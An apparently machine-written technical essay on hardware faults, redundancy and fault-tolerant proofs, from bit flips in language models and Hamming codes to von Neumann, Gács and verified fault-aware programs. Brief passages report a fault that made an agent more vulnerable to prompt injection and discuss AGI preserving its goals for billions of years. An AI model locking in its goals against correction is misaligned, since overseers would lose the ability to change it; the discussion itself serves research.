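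A single error ended a public log of website certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. The log, DigiCert's Yeti2022, computed a short fingerprint called a hash for each entry, combined these into one hash for the whole log, and signed it. In June 2021, Google's monitoring detected a problem that investigators traced to one flipped bit in an entry's hash. Every later hash of the whole log was computed from the wrong one. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) called the error "non-recoverable", because repairing it would require finding an entry that produces the wrong hash, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time. The log was useless from then on, but *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explains that people browsing the web were unaffected.

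AI training is similar, since each step adjusts the parameters that the previous step produced. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted some of the calculations in 1% of the training steps of two small language models, but left the stored parameters alone. Many errors in the model's predictions caused a jump in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, but the jump faded over later steps.

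Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model pays attention to, had little effect on the loss at first but had raised it the most by the end of training. An operator who watched only for sudden jumps in the loss would miss the most lasting damage.

Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, far more than one particle would. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found a similar effect on real defective machines, where the loss stayed close to normal while the parameters drifted away from those that healthy machines computed.

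### How many faults do no harm

Most single bit flips in a language model change nothing that a user could see. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped one bit in a randomly chosen GPU instruction while a model was running, and repeated this thousands of times on each of six small models. On average, 78.3% of the flips had no effect on the output. The other 21.7% either crashed the program or changed its answer. With eight flips per run, the share of runs with problems rose to 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a problem, we would expect

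1 − 0.783⁸ ≈ 0.859

or 85.9%, so the flips seem to act almost independently.

A crash often keeps a program from violating a proved property. Hoare's P{Q}R concerns only what is true after the program finishes, so a heater routine that crashes before returning a number hasn't violated its specification. The controller still needs a safe response to a crash, such as turning the heater off.

The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on the bit's position. Language models store most numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. Chai and colleagues found that flips in the lowest digits silently changed the output less than 1% of the time, compared with up to 24% for the highest bit of the exponent. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a test of all 32 bit positions in a GPU register during the training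 of a small model, in which flips at 22 positions had no measurable effect on the final loss.

Even when a flip changes the output, the answer is often still right. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three models on 13 sets of questions, with one flip per answer. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 on mathematics and programming. A flip in a stored parameter tends to harm a long answer more than a temporary error in a calculation does, because the model reuses the wrong parameter for every later word.

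In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) kept two bits flipped in one parameter throughout a task. On a set of smart-home tasks, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. On other tasks, agents sometimes noticed that a command had no effect and issued a corrected one.

In rare cases, a flip does far more damage than these averages. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that certain single flips can ruin a small language model, and Zheng and colleagues reduced the accuracy of image-recognition and robot-control models by up to 99% with one flip. Most of these experiments also flipped only one bit, but most of the bit-flip errors in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* involved more than one.

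We also can't infer from the figures for language models how a proof checker would behave. Changing the last digit of one parameter among billions hardly matters, but changing the last bit of the heater's limit turns 100 into 101 and violates the specification. Flipping the bit that records whether the checker accepted a proof reverses the verdict. Many flips will still be harmless, as they were in the Java experiment, but someone would have to measure how many for the particular checker.

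An experiment by Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, is closer to the updater's situation. Companies that run language models often process a shared set of instructions once, store the result and reuse it for every request. In the widely used software they tested, nothing checks the stored result again. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit in it and compared the answers before and after:

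| Task | Correct answers that changed | Share of those changes that made the answer wrong | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |

In both cases, about 3 in every 1,000 correct answers became wrong. The shared instructions also told the model not to give medical advice. Yamamoto and Matsuura tried 30 flips at one bit position, and with 11 of them the model refused at least one medical question as instructed but then made a medical claim. Most of the wrong answers looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, so they recommend checking the stored data instead of watching the answers.

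One fault that Rubey and colleagues studied made an agent less secure without making it worse at its tasks. They tested the agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. With the fault, the attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 56% to 58%. An updater that selected new versions by benchmark score would have accepted the damaged one.

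## Redundancy and error correction

Extra bits, extra processors and spare copies of a program can stop a fault from becoming a failure. Each covers only some faults in some parts of the machine, and most depend on faults being independent.

### Error-correcting memory

The simplest protection for stored data is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the total number of 1s even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position. Richard Hamming's codes, invented in 1950, find the position by using several parity bits that cover different groups of bits.

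The heater's limit of 100 is 01100100 in binary. To protect the first half, 0110, we can number seven positions from 1 to 7, put the data bits at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and use the rest for check bits:

| Position of check bit | Positions in its group | Value that makes the group even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |

The memory then holds 1100110. The flip that turns 100 into 228 changes position 3 from 0 to 1. Groups 1 and 2 become odd, while group 4 stays even. Adding the numbers of the odd groups gives 1 + 2 = 3, the position of the flipped bit, so the memory controller flips it back. This works for any single flip because each position from 1 to 7 is the sum of a different selection from 1, 2 and 4.

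If two bits flip, this code can identify the wrong position. For example, if positions 3 and 5 flip, groups 2 and 4 become odd, and their sum gives position 6, which didn't flip. An eighth bit, set to make the total number of 1s even, lets the controller detect double flips. One flip makes the total odd, but two flips leave it even while some groups are odd, so the controller reports an error instead of trying to repair the word. Three flips can still go undetected. If positions 3, 5 and 6 flip, all three groups are even and only the total is odd. The controller then treats this as a flip of the eighth bit, and the program reads 132 instead of 100.

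Servers commonly use the same method with 64 data bits and 8 check bits. If each of the 72 bits flips independently with a small probability q between repairs, the probability of a double error in the word is about

(72 × 71 / 2) × q² = 2,556 q²

After one bit in a word flips, a second may flip before anything rewrites the word. Many machines therefore regularly reread all their memory and repair the errors they find, a process called scrubbing. Suppose that the probability q of a given bit flipping is 10⁻¹⁰ per day and a server has 64 gigabytes of memory, or 8 billion words. With daily scrubbing, the expected number of double errors in 1,000 days is about 0.0002. Without any repairs, q reaches 10⁻⁷ over that period and the expected number is 0.2, a thousand times as many. Scrubbing matters most for code that programs seldom use, such as a proof checker's test for an unusual rule.

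The formula is too optimistic if flips come in groups. One particle can flip several neighbouring cells, and a broken chip can corrupt many bits at once. Manufacturers can spread each word over many chips, so that one broken chip damages only one bit per word. Zheng and colleagues point out that many off-the-shelf GPUs have no error correction, which uses 10–20% more memory and reduces speed by 2–3%. Error correction protects a number only after the processor has stored it, so if a faulty adder wrongly produces 228, the memory will preserve that error.

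### Three copies and a vote

To catch errors in the calculation itself, engineers can run it on three processors and take the majority answer. Suppose each processor is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 10⁻⁶ this is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or one wrong answer in 330 billion runs instead of one in a million. The formula fits a yes-or-no verdict because two wrong answers always agree. If the output is a number, such as a heater setting, two random errors would usually differ, and the controller could turn the heater off when there is no majority.

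But something has to count the votes. If the voter reverses the verdict with probability v, the overall probability of error is

v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³)

With v = 10⁻⁶, this is slightly more than 10⁻⁶, so three processors and a voter are no better than one processor. With v = 10⁻⁹, it is about 1.003 × 10⁻⁹, and making the processors more reliable would hardly reduce it. Triplication is still often worthwhile, because a majority voter for three bits needs only a few logic gates and can be far more reliable than a whole processor.

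### Reliable computing from unreliable parts

The next stage of a calculation can also have three copies, each with its own voter. A wrong vote then affects only one copy, and the next round of voting can correct it. This idea comes from lectures that von Neumann gave in 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He considered networks of simple components that each give the wrong output with probability ε every time they operate.

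Suppose three lines should carry the same signal, and each is wrong with probability η. After a vote, the probability of error is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), the same formula as before. If ε is 1% and the lines start with an error rate of 20%, successive rounds of voting reduce it to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%. The error rate can't fall below ε, because the last voter can fail too. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate instead approaches 50%, where the output carries no information about the correct signal.

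A real calculation also has to combine different signals, which adds errors between votes. Von Neumann's construction for this case requires ε below 0.73% and gives a final error rate of about 4ε. Each further step in the calculation triples the number of components. He calculated that 160 steps would require more components than there are electrons in the universe.

With von Neumann's second method, multiplexing, the circuit grows much more slowly. Each signal is carried on a bundle of N lines. The signal counts as yes if at least 93% of the lines are on, and as no if at most 7% are on. After each operation, a restoring stage combines lines from different parts of the bundle, which pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. The method works if ε is below 1.07%. With ε = 0.5%, his formula gives a failure probability per operation of about 3% for 1,000 lines, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 lines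 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20,000 lines.

In a machine that carries each signal on a bundle of lines, no single faulty component inside can reverse a signal. But an output device such as a heater needs a single power setting, and the component that converts the bundle into that setting has its own error rate.

Von Neumann considered bundles of this size impractical for the technology of 1952. Modern components fail much less often than once in 200 operations, so engineers need far fewer copies. His assumption about independence is harder to meet. He called it "unrealistic" to give every component the same constant error probability, because the probability may depend on the inputs, the component's history and its surroundings.

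He also warned about circuits that feed their output back into their input. In his example, a component fires on every second clock tick and stores one bit by firing on either the even or the odd ticks. If it misses a tick, it switches from even to odd and stays there, so the machine "remembers its mistakes". Multiplexing avoids this by shuffling the lines so an error doesn't keep returning to the same component. The heater updater's wrong limit of 228 passes through a similar loop with each rewrite.

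### Repairing the structure that makes repairs

In von Neumann's model, faults never damage the wiring. A self-modifying program has less protection, because the code that organises its redundancy is also data in memory. Peter Gács has studied this problem using cellular automata, which are arrays of identical cells that each update their state based on the states of their neighbours. Gács (1986) observed that stored information decays and that a machine must therefore actively maintain it. Comparing two copies from time to time isn't enough for a large machine, since both will probably contain errors by the next comparison.

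*Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) describes a one-dimensional automaton whose cells are grouped into blocks called colonies. Each colony simulates one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Roughly speaking, it takes two nearby faults on the first level to cause one on the second, so an error probability of ε becomes about ε². The second automaton's cells also form colonies, which simulate a third automaton, and so on. Ignoring constant factors, an error probability of 10⁻³ becomes 10⁻⁶, then 10⁻¹², then 10⁻²⁴.

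To work together, the cells in a colony have to store their positions and how far the current calculation has got. A burst of faults can destroy this structure as well as the data. Gács handles each kind of damage differently:

- If data changes, the colony repairs it with repeated calculations and error-correcting codes.
- If a cell's position doesn't fit with its neighbours' positions, the conflicting cells erase themselves and the neighbours rebuild them.
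- If a burst leaves a complete colony in the wrong place, its cells all agree with each other and can't detect the problem. The automaton therefore has rules for dealing with misplaced colonies.
- To prevent changes to the repair program, Gács builds it into the fixed rule by which every cell updates.

The last measure matters most for self-modifying code. It puts the repair program where the fault model allows no faults, rather than repairing it after it is corrupted. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) does the same for a Turing machine, a simple computer whose single head reads and writes symbols along a tape. Ordinary programs run on a separate track of the tape. One of them could be an updater that rewrites itself indefinitely, but nothing could rewrite the repair program.

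The theorems differ in what they allow to go wrong:

| Theorem | What can fail | What never fails |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | The output of any component | The wiring |
| Gács | The state of any cell | The update rule |
| Çapuni and Gács | Any action of the head | The table of instructions, and symbols on the tape away from the head |

All of these constructions need faults to be independent or nearly so. Çapuni and Gács, for example, require that for any k chosen steps, the probability of faults in all of them is at most εᵏ. They also assume that the tape doesn't decay by itself, because a single head couldn't repair a long tape quickly enough. If ε is small enough, their Turing machine eventually gives the right answer with probability at least 1 minus a constant times ε.

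None of these theorems covers a defective processor core that always gets the same addition wrong, because such a core has, in effect, a different update rule. In *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications*, Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2012) use related methods to design tile patterns that tolerate scattered errors. They say that their model of independent errors has "no direct physical meaning".

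Even with independent faults, no finite noisy automaton remembers anything forever. For an automaton with N cells, Gács shows that the probability of a stored symbol being wrong at time t is less than

dε + t × ε^h(N)

where d is a constant and h(N) grows with N. The first term covers recent errors that the automaton hasn't repaired yet. The second grows with time, but a larger automaton can make it extremely small. Building one would be difficult. According to Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024), in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, very few people have even managed to simulate Gács's automaton, because it is so large and complicated.

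### Faults that copies share

A common-mode fault is a single cause that makes several supposedly independent copies fail together. If such a cause has probability c, three copies with a perfect voter fail with a probability of about

c + 3p²

If p is 10⁻⁶ and only 1% of these errors have a shared cause, then c is 10⁻⁸, which is over 3,000 times as large as 3p². Adding more copies reduces the 3p² term but leaves c unchanged.

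*Radshield* (Wang, Myint and colleagues, 2025) describes how redundant computation can fail on spacecraft that use ordinary smartphone processors. Three cores running the same calculation may share a cache without error correction. If a bit flips there, all three read the same wrong number and agree on the wrong answer. *Radshield* divides the work into small tasks and schedules them so that no two tasks read the same data in the same round. Between rounds it clears the unprotected caches, so each copy fetches its data again from protected storage.

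Identical copies can also share a design error, a software bug, a drop in supply voltage or a manufacturing defect from the same batch of chips. Using processors from different manufacturers removes some of these shared problems, but it doesn't help if every processor receives the same wrong specification.

### A protected rewrite

The heater's updater could combine these measures as follows:

1. Keep the specification in read-only memory, with a separate copy for each checker. The updater can't change it, even as part of a rewrite with a valid proof.
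2. Send the candidate and its proof to three checkers on processors from different manufacturers, preferably running independently written checking programs. Each one computes a hash of the candidate, works out what the proof must establish and checks the proof.
3. Continue only if all three accept and their hashes agree.
4. Write the candidate to an unused area of memory, read it back from the memory itself and not from a cache, and compare its hash with the checkers' hash.
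5. Switch to the new routine, but keep the old one and its hash.
6. Recompute the installed routine's hash regularly, and restore the older version if it has changed.

The specification gets the strongest protection because an error there makes every later check useless, and because it is small enough to protect well. Zheng and colleagues use a similar approach for AI models on a chip with only a few megabytes of highly reliable memory. They reserve that memory for the values where a bit flip would do the most damage, because passing all the data through it made the models over 1,000 times slower. They compare the model's parameters, which are in ordinary memory, with a reference copy elsewhere. If they find an error, they restart from the affected layer. This slows the model by less than 9%, but it assumes that the reference copy, the registers and the caches have no faults.

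Requiring all three checkers to accept is safer than taking a majority. If each checker independently gives the wrong verdict with probability 10⁻⁶, a bad candidate passes with probability 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 3 × 10⁻¹². About 3 in every million good candidates are wrongly rejected, but these only need to be checked again. The updater should also store each verdict as a long pattern of bits, so that a single flipped bit can't turn a rejection into an acceptance.

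The hash comparison in step 4 catches a bit that flips in the spare area after the check. Step 6 catches later flips in the installed routine, though the heater may receive a wrong setting before the next comparison.

Restoring an older version removes a fault only if that version predates the fault. If a wrong limit entered the updater three versions ago, the previous version contains it too. The original version should therefore stay in read-only memory.

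A matching hash also can't show that the processor executes the bytes correctly. The controller could run the routine on three processors and use the lowest result, which exceeds 100 only if all three results do. The part that picks the lowest result limits the reliability of the whole system, as the voter did earlier. Proving that this procedure works would require a machine model that includes faults.

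### Preserving an AI's goals for a billion years

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence could make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly into the far future. They think institutions built on such AI could pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument relies partly on digital error correction.

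In the comments on *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden estimated how much redundancy it would take to store a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, and a system that resets all copies of each bit to their majority value once a day. With three copies, a given bit has a probability of about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² of being lost each day, and about 2 million bits would be wrong after a billion years. With five copies, the petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. To guard against accidents such as earthquakes, Finnveden would keep five copies at each of five sites, for a total of 25 copies of each bit.

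The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out voting errors. Resetting every bit daily for a billion years takes about 3 × 10²⁷ votes. If a single voter reset all five copies of a bit, it would need an error rate below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ to keep the chance of any loss under 1%. Finnveden expects that a clever design can make voting errors negligible, and von Neumann's solution of giving each copy its own voter supports him. A wrong vote then spoils only one copy, and the next day's vote repairs it. Even if voters made errors as often as bits flip, the chance of losing anything would rise only from about 0.01% to 0.08%.

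The assumption that the copies fail independently is much less secure. If a faulty update to the copying software damaged all 25 copies once every million years on average, this would happen about 1,000 times in a billion years. To have a 99% chance of avoiding it for that long, such events would have to occur less than once every 100 billion years on average, and nobody could establish that by observation. Finnveden also assumes that a working civilisation will keep supplying electricity and replacing hardware throughout.

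Storing bits is also easier than preserving goals. Finnveden says the argument is straightforward if an AI keeps its goals in a separate file. If its goals are spread through everything it has learned, as they seem to be in humans, new experiences might change them without any hardware fault. In *The control problem*, an online debate about whether AI can be kept safe, one participant suggested that an AI could use enough error-correcting codes to avoid corruption until the heat death of the universe. Another objected that this gave the codes a "magical quality" across different levels of the system. Gács's automaton can correct errors on several levels at once, but only because exact rules define what a healthy colony looks like, and nobody has comparable rules for goals.

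A reader of *AGI and lock-in* suggested that an AI might accept a convincing but mistaken argument about how to achieve its goal. If every AI in the civilisation had the same flaw in its reasoning, they would all accept the argument, just as three cores that read a wrong number from a shared cache would all agree on it. Finnveden agreed that this was an open problem and proposed repeating the reasoning under different conditions and having many different people and AIs review it. Error correction can't help, because it would preserve the mistaken conclusion as reliably as the original goal.

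## Proofs that allow for hardware faults

An ordinary program proof assumes that every instruction executes correctly, so it can't show that redundancy protects against hardware faults. Showing this requires a machine model in which instructions can go wrong.

Verifiers build such a model by adding fault steps to the normal ones. At each point in the program, the modelled machine may execute the next instruction properly or do something wrong that the fault model allows. A fault-aware proof has to show that the property holds in every execution that can result. The theorem has a familiar form,

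(H′ and A) ⇒ P

but H′ assumes only that the hardware obeys the machine model apart from the faults in the fault model. H′ is true of more real machines than the original H, so the guarantee covers more of them. It is also harder to prove, and for many programs it is false.

The heater's four-line routine is one of those programs. Suppose that the processor may skip one instruction each time the routine runs:

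| Skipped line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1: c := 100 | c keeps an old value. If that is 228, a request for 250 returns 228 |
| 2: if x ≤ c, go to line 4 | The routine returns 100, which is allowed |
| 3: x := c | A request for 250 returns 250 |
| 4: return x | The processor runs whatever comes next in memory |

Three of the four skips can break the limit, so the routine cannot have a valid proof under this fault model without some redundancy.

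*Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (Boston, Gong and Carbin, 2018) describes Leto, a verification system that takes the fault model as a separate input. To allow at most one wrong multiplication, for example, the user defines a variable called upset, initially false, and two versions of the multiplication operator. One version returns the right product, and the other can return any number but is available only while upset is false, and using it makes upset true. Leto checks the program's assertions for every possible choice between the two versions. Users can swap in a different fault model, such as one for Rowhammer attacks, in which writing to certain parts of memory may leave a number that is too large. Leto can also compare a faulty run with a fault-free run of the same program, for example to prove that their results differ by less than some amount.

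### Two copies of every calculation

In *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007), Perry, Mackey and colleagues complained that published methods for protecting programs from transient faults had no rigorous proof that they worked. They designed a simple processor and a type system for its programs, meaning a set of rules that a checker can apply to a program without running it. Any program that follows the rules tolerates any single fault in their fault model.

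The fault model allows one fault per run. A fault can replace the contents of any register, including the program counters that mark the current instruction, with any other number. It can also change an entry in a queue of numbers waiting to go to memory. The model has no separate rule for a fault in the adder, because it has the same effect as a correct addition followed by a fault in the register that holds the sum. The model assumes that error-correcting codes fully protect memory, including the program's instructions, and that no instruction changes on its way to the processor.

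Each program does its calculations twice, once in a "green" copy and once in a "blue" copy. Errors matter only if they reach memory, where an output device such as the heater could read them. The green copy therefore can't write to memory. It puts the address and the number into the queue, and the blue copy's store instruction compares them with its own address and number. If they match, the processor writes the number to memory. If not, it signals a fault. To send the setting 100 to a heater that reads address 256, the program would be:

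```
1   r1 := 100                                   (green)
2   r2 := 256                                   (green)
3   put r1 in the queue for address r2          (green)
4   r3 := 100                                   (blue)
5   r4 := 256                                   (blue)
6   store r3 at address r4 if the queue agrees  (blue)
```

If a particle turns the 100 in r1 into 228, r3 still holds 100 and line 6 detects the mismatch. Ordinary hardware couldn't guarantee this, because even if the program compared the two copies itself, a fault might change the number after the comparison and before the store. The heater's updater has the same gap between check and use. Combining the comparison and the store in one instruction removes the gap from the program. A fault could still occur inside that instruction, and Perry and colleagues leave preventing that to the hardware designer. Jumps work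 similarly, with the blue copy checking the destination set by the green copy.

The type of each number records its colour, the kind of data it is and an expression for the value it should have if no fault occurs. The checker requires numbers to depend only on numbers of the same colour, so a single fault can corrupt only one colour. Every store and jump needs both a green and a blue copy. The checker also uses the expressions, in reasoning similar to Hoare logic, to confirm that the two copies are equal when no fault occurs.

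Colours greatly simplify the proof. Once a fault has hit a green register, the proof assumes nothing about the green numbers and relies on the blue ones, so it needs no separate case for each possible wrong value, such as 228 or 36.

The main theorem guarantees that a run with one fault either produces exactly the same outputs as the program's fault-free run or produces a correct initial part of them before the processor signals a fault. Another theorem rules out false alarms. One such fault would never make a heater controller built this way send a wrong setting, but it could stop the controller from sending any, so the controller would still need a safe response to the signal.

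The second copy roughly doubles the number of instructions. Perry and colleagues tested standard benchmark programs on an Intel Itanium 2 processor, using extra instructions to imitate the new hardware. Average running time rose by only 34%, which they attribute to efficient scheduling of the two copies.

The type checker also catches a mistake that an ordinary compiler could make. Compilers often remove repeated calculations, and r3 and r4 repeat r1 and r2, so a compiler could delete lines 4 and 5 and use r1 and r2 in line 6. On a machine without faults, the shorter program does the same thing. But if a fault changes r1 to 228 before line 3, 228 goes into the queue, line 6 compares it with the same wrong number in r1, and the heater receives 228. The type checker rejects the shorter program because line 6 needs blue numbers and r1 is green.

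The fault model allows for only one wrong register, so the theorem doesn't cover a defective adder that produces the same error in both copies.

### One proof for every circuit

The type checker has to examine each program. In *Formal Verification of Automatic Circuit Transformations for Fault-Tolerance*, Burlyaev and Fradet (2015) instead proved that certain automatic procedures can add fault protection to any circuit. They wrote their proofs in Coq, a program for constructing and checking proofs.

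The faults in the model are glitches, brief disturbances in a signal caused by a particle strike. A wire carries 0, 1 or a glitch. Some logic gates can stop a glitch. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 if one input is 0, even if the other carries a glitch. If the glitch reaches a memory cell, the cell may store either 0 or 1, and the proof has to cover both cases. One glitch can reach several cells, so the model includes faults that flip more than one bit.

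The simplest procedure makes three copies of the circuit and adds majority voters after the memory cells. The proof depends on two facts: a glitch can corrupt only one copy, and the voters make all three copies correct again after one more clock cycle without a glitch. The circuit therefore tolerates one glitch every two cycles for as long as it runs. For a controller that runs for years, this guarantee is more suitable than one that allows a single fault per run.

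Burlyaev and Fradet were mainly interested in a more complicated procedure called double-time redundancy, which needs much less extra hardware. The circuit processes each input twice and compares the results. If they differ, it goes back to a saved state and calculates again. During this recovery it processes each input only once, so it runs at double speed and catches up. Recovery takes up to nine cycles, and the theorem allows one glitch every ten cycles.

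At a billion cycles per second, ten cycles last 10 nanoseconds. If glitches happened at random about once a day, the chance of another within 10 nanoseconds would be

10⁻⁸ seconds / 86,400 seconds ≈ 10⁻¹³

so the fault model would almost always hold. A permanent defect that disturbed the same wire in every cycle would violate it immediately.

The proof for double-time redundancy took one person about five months and 7,000 lines, compared with 700 lines for triplication. All the proofs share another 5,000 lines. Burlyaev and Fradet found no real errors in the design, but they did find some imprecise points. For example, an earlier description had not made clear how the triplicated control unit connected to the rest of the circuit. The theorem assumes that no glitch occurs in the first two cycles, before the circuit has properly saved a state. It also doesn't cover the final vote. A glitch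 can occur after the last voters, so the circuit produces three copies of its output for the receiver to vote on.

### Programs that tolerate a skipped instruction

LAPSE applies fault-aware proofs to machine code for existing processors and does not require special store instructions. Averill and colleagues implemented it for RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, using Rocq (formerly Coq). Their fault model allows the processor to skip instructions. Attackers can cause skips by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply or clock, and radiation can cause them too. Often, when an instruction seems to have been skipped, the processor has executed a corrupted version that had no relevant effect.

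LAPSE puts a branch before every instruction. On one side the processor executes the instruction, and on the other it skips the instruction, which counts as one of the allowed faults. The user chooses the maximum number of skips and how many instructions must separate them. The proof must cover both sides of every branch.

The programs protect themselves by repeating instructions. Averill and colleagues' example is a routine that follows a linked list to its last item. It has six instructions, and the protected version contains each of them twice in a row. If the processor skips one, it still executes the other. Treating the heater's routine in the same way gives:

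```
1   c := 100
2   c := 100
3   if x ≤ c, go to line 7
4   if x ≤ c, go to line 7
5   x := c
6   x := c
7   return x
8   return x
```

No single skip can now make the routine return more than 100.

Repetition works only if executing an instruction twice has the same effect as executing it once. Adding 1 to a register `a` twice would add 2. The protected program therefore computes `a + 1` twice, storing the result in a spare register `t` each time, and then copies `t` into `a` twice.

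A proof that code tolerates skipped instructions may not hold for other faults. If the 100 in line 2 of the heater's routine becomes 228, that line overwrites the correct limit from line 1, and the doubled routine is as unsafe as the original. The bit flip that turns B8 into B9 on x86 also does more than skip an instruction, because it overwrites another register.

#### The case studies

Averill and colleagues proved three routines correct with at most one skipped instruction. Two come from widely used cryptographic software:

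| Routine | What it does | Main proof without faults | Main proof with one skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRYPTO_memcmp, from OpenSSL | Compares two blocks of memory | 60 lines, 1 hour | 60 lines, 15 minutes |
| br_ccopy, from BearSSL | Copies a block of memory if a control value is 1 | 80 lines, 1 hour | 90 lines, 30 minutes |
| Password checker | Runs CRYPTO_memcmp three times and takes a vote | 260 lines | 400 lines |

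The times are for an expert who wrote the ordinary proof first and then adapted it. The same method showed that the protected CRYPTO_memcmp tolerates two skips if they are not consecutive.

Allowing for faults can multiply the proof work by up to n^k, where n is the number of instructions that the proof steps through and k is the number of faults. For 50 instructions, the work could grow by a factor of 50 with one skip, 2,500 with two and 125,000 with three. In the small example that Averill and colleagues drew, allowing for skips raised the number of paths to check from 4 to 12. The increase hardly mattered in the first two routines, because the repeated instructions bring the program back to its normal state almost immediately. The original argument then works again, and LAPSE can apply it automatically to each new path.

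The password checker was harder and took an intermediate user 12 hours. RISC-V programs use the same register for a routine's first input and its result, so a repeated call would receive the first call's result as its input. This means the checker can't repeat its calls to CRYPTO_memcmp. It relies on the vote to correct a skipped call, so the proof has to track whether a fault has already happened and in which of the three comparisons.

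LAPSE doesn't yet cover corrupted memory or registers. Averill and colleagues expect that listing every possible register fault would add several hundred cases at each step. Perry and colleagues avoid these extra cases with their colours, but their method needs two separate copies of the calculation and special hardware.

LAPSE can represent self-modifying code. In its underlying framework, the instruction at an address depends on the machine's current state, including memory, so writing to memory can change the program. In all three case studies, however, the code stays the same throughout.

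### Guarantees with a probability

Assuming at most one fault per run makes proofs easier, but real hardware can fault more than once. Another approach is to give each operation a probability of failure and calculate how likely the whole program is to succeed.

*Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) introduced a programming language called Rely. The programmer marks which data and operations may be unreliable, and a separate file gives the probability that each kind of operation works. Rely calculates a lower bound on the probability that the result is the same as on a perfect machine. If a result depends on n operations that each fail independently with probability p, the bound is (1 − p)ⁿ.

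Their main example comes from video compression. The program compares a block of 16 × 16 pixels with 20 blocks from an earlier frame and returns the number of the most similar one. Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard's 2016 version of the article gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for each unreliable calculation, comparison or reading from memory. The code contains:

- 7 readings and 3 calculations for each pixel, or 20 × 256 × 10 = 51,200 in total
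- 3 readings and 1 comparison for each block to update the best match, or 20 × 4 = 80 in total
- 1 reading to return the answer.

That makes 51,281 chances to fail, and

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^51,281 ≈ 0.994885

The programmer had asked for a reliability of at least 0.99, so the program passes. The true reliability is probably higher, because many pixel errors wouldn't change which block is most similar. The required reliability is multiplied by the probability that the inputs are correct, so if all the pixels are correct with probability 0.98, the answer is correct with probability at least 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97. Rely can therefore check each function separately and combine the results.

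*Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) gives a bound of 0.992832 for the same program without assuming that failures are independent. A higher bound of 0.994872 holds however the failures are linked, because the chance that at least one of the 51,281 operations fails is at most 51,281 × 10⁻⁷. The lower figure seems to come from counting 14 possible failures per pixel instead of 10, since 20 × 256 × 14 × 10⁻⁷ is 0.007168, exactly the difference between 0.992832 and 1. So links between failures hardly affect the bound if every operation has to succeed, but they matter far more when copies are supposed to correct each other.

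Requiring exactly the right number is stricter than necessary for the heater, since a limit that has fallen from 100 to 96 is wrong but safe. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) is closer to what the engineer needs, because it combines reliability with an analysis of the range of values each variable can take.

#### Loops without a fixed length

If each pass of a loop updates a variable using unreliable operations and the variable's earlier value, the variable's reliability falls with every pass. When the loop has no maximum number of passes, Rely has to assign the variable a reliability of zero. A program that writes each new version of itself from the previous version is a loop of this kind.

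*Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that can handle some loops with no fixed maximum number of iterations. In one example, a program starts at position 1 and stops when it reaches 100. At each step it moves forward one place with probability ¾ or back one place with probability ¼, while the hardware fails with probability p = 10⁻⁷. There is no limit on how many steps a run can take.

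To bound the probability of finishing without a failure, they look for a function f(x) that never overestimates this probability from position x. It is enough for f(x) to stay between 0 and 1 and to satisfy

f(x) ≤ (1 − p) × [¾ f(x + 1) + ¼ f(x − 1)]

They try f(x) = e^(ax + b). Dividing both sides by f(x) turns the condition into

1 ≤ (1 − p) × (¾eᵃ + ¼e⁻ᵃ)

The second bracket is at least e^(a/2), by a standard result called Jensen's inequality, so a ≈ 2p = 2 × 10⁻⁷ is large enough. To keep f(100) from exceeding 1, b has to be −100a. The bound from the starting position is then

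f(1) = e^(−99a) ≈ e^(−0.0000198) ≈ 0.99998

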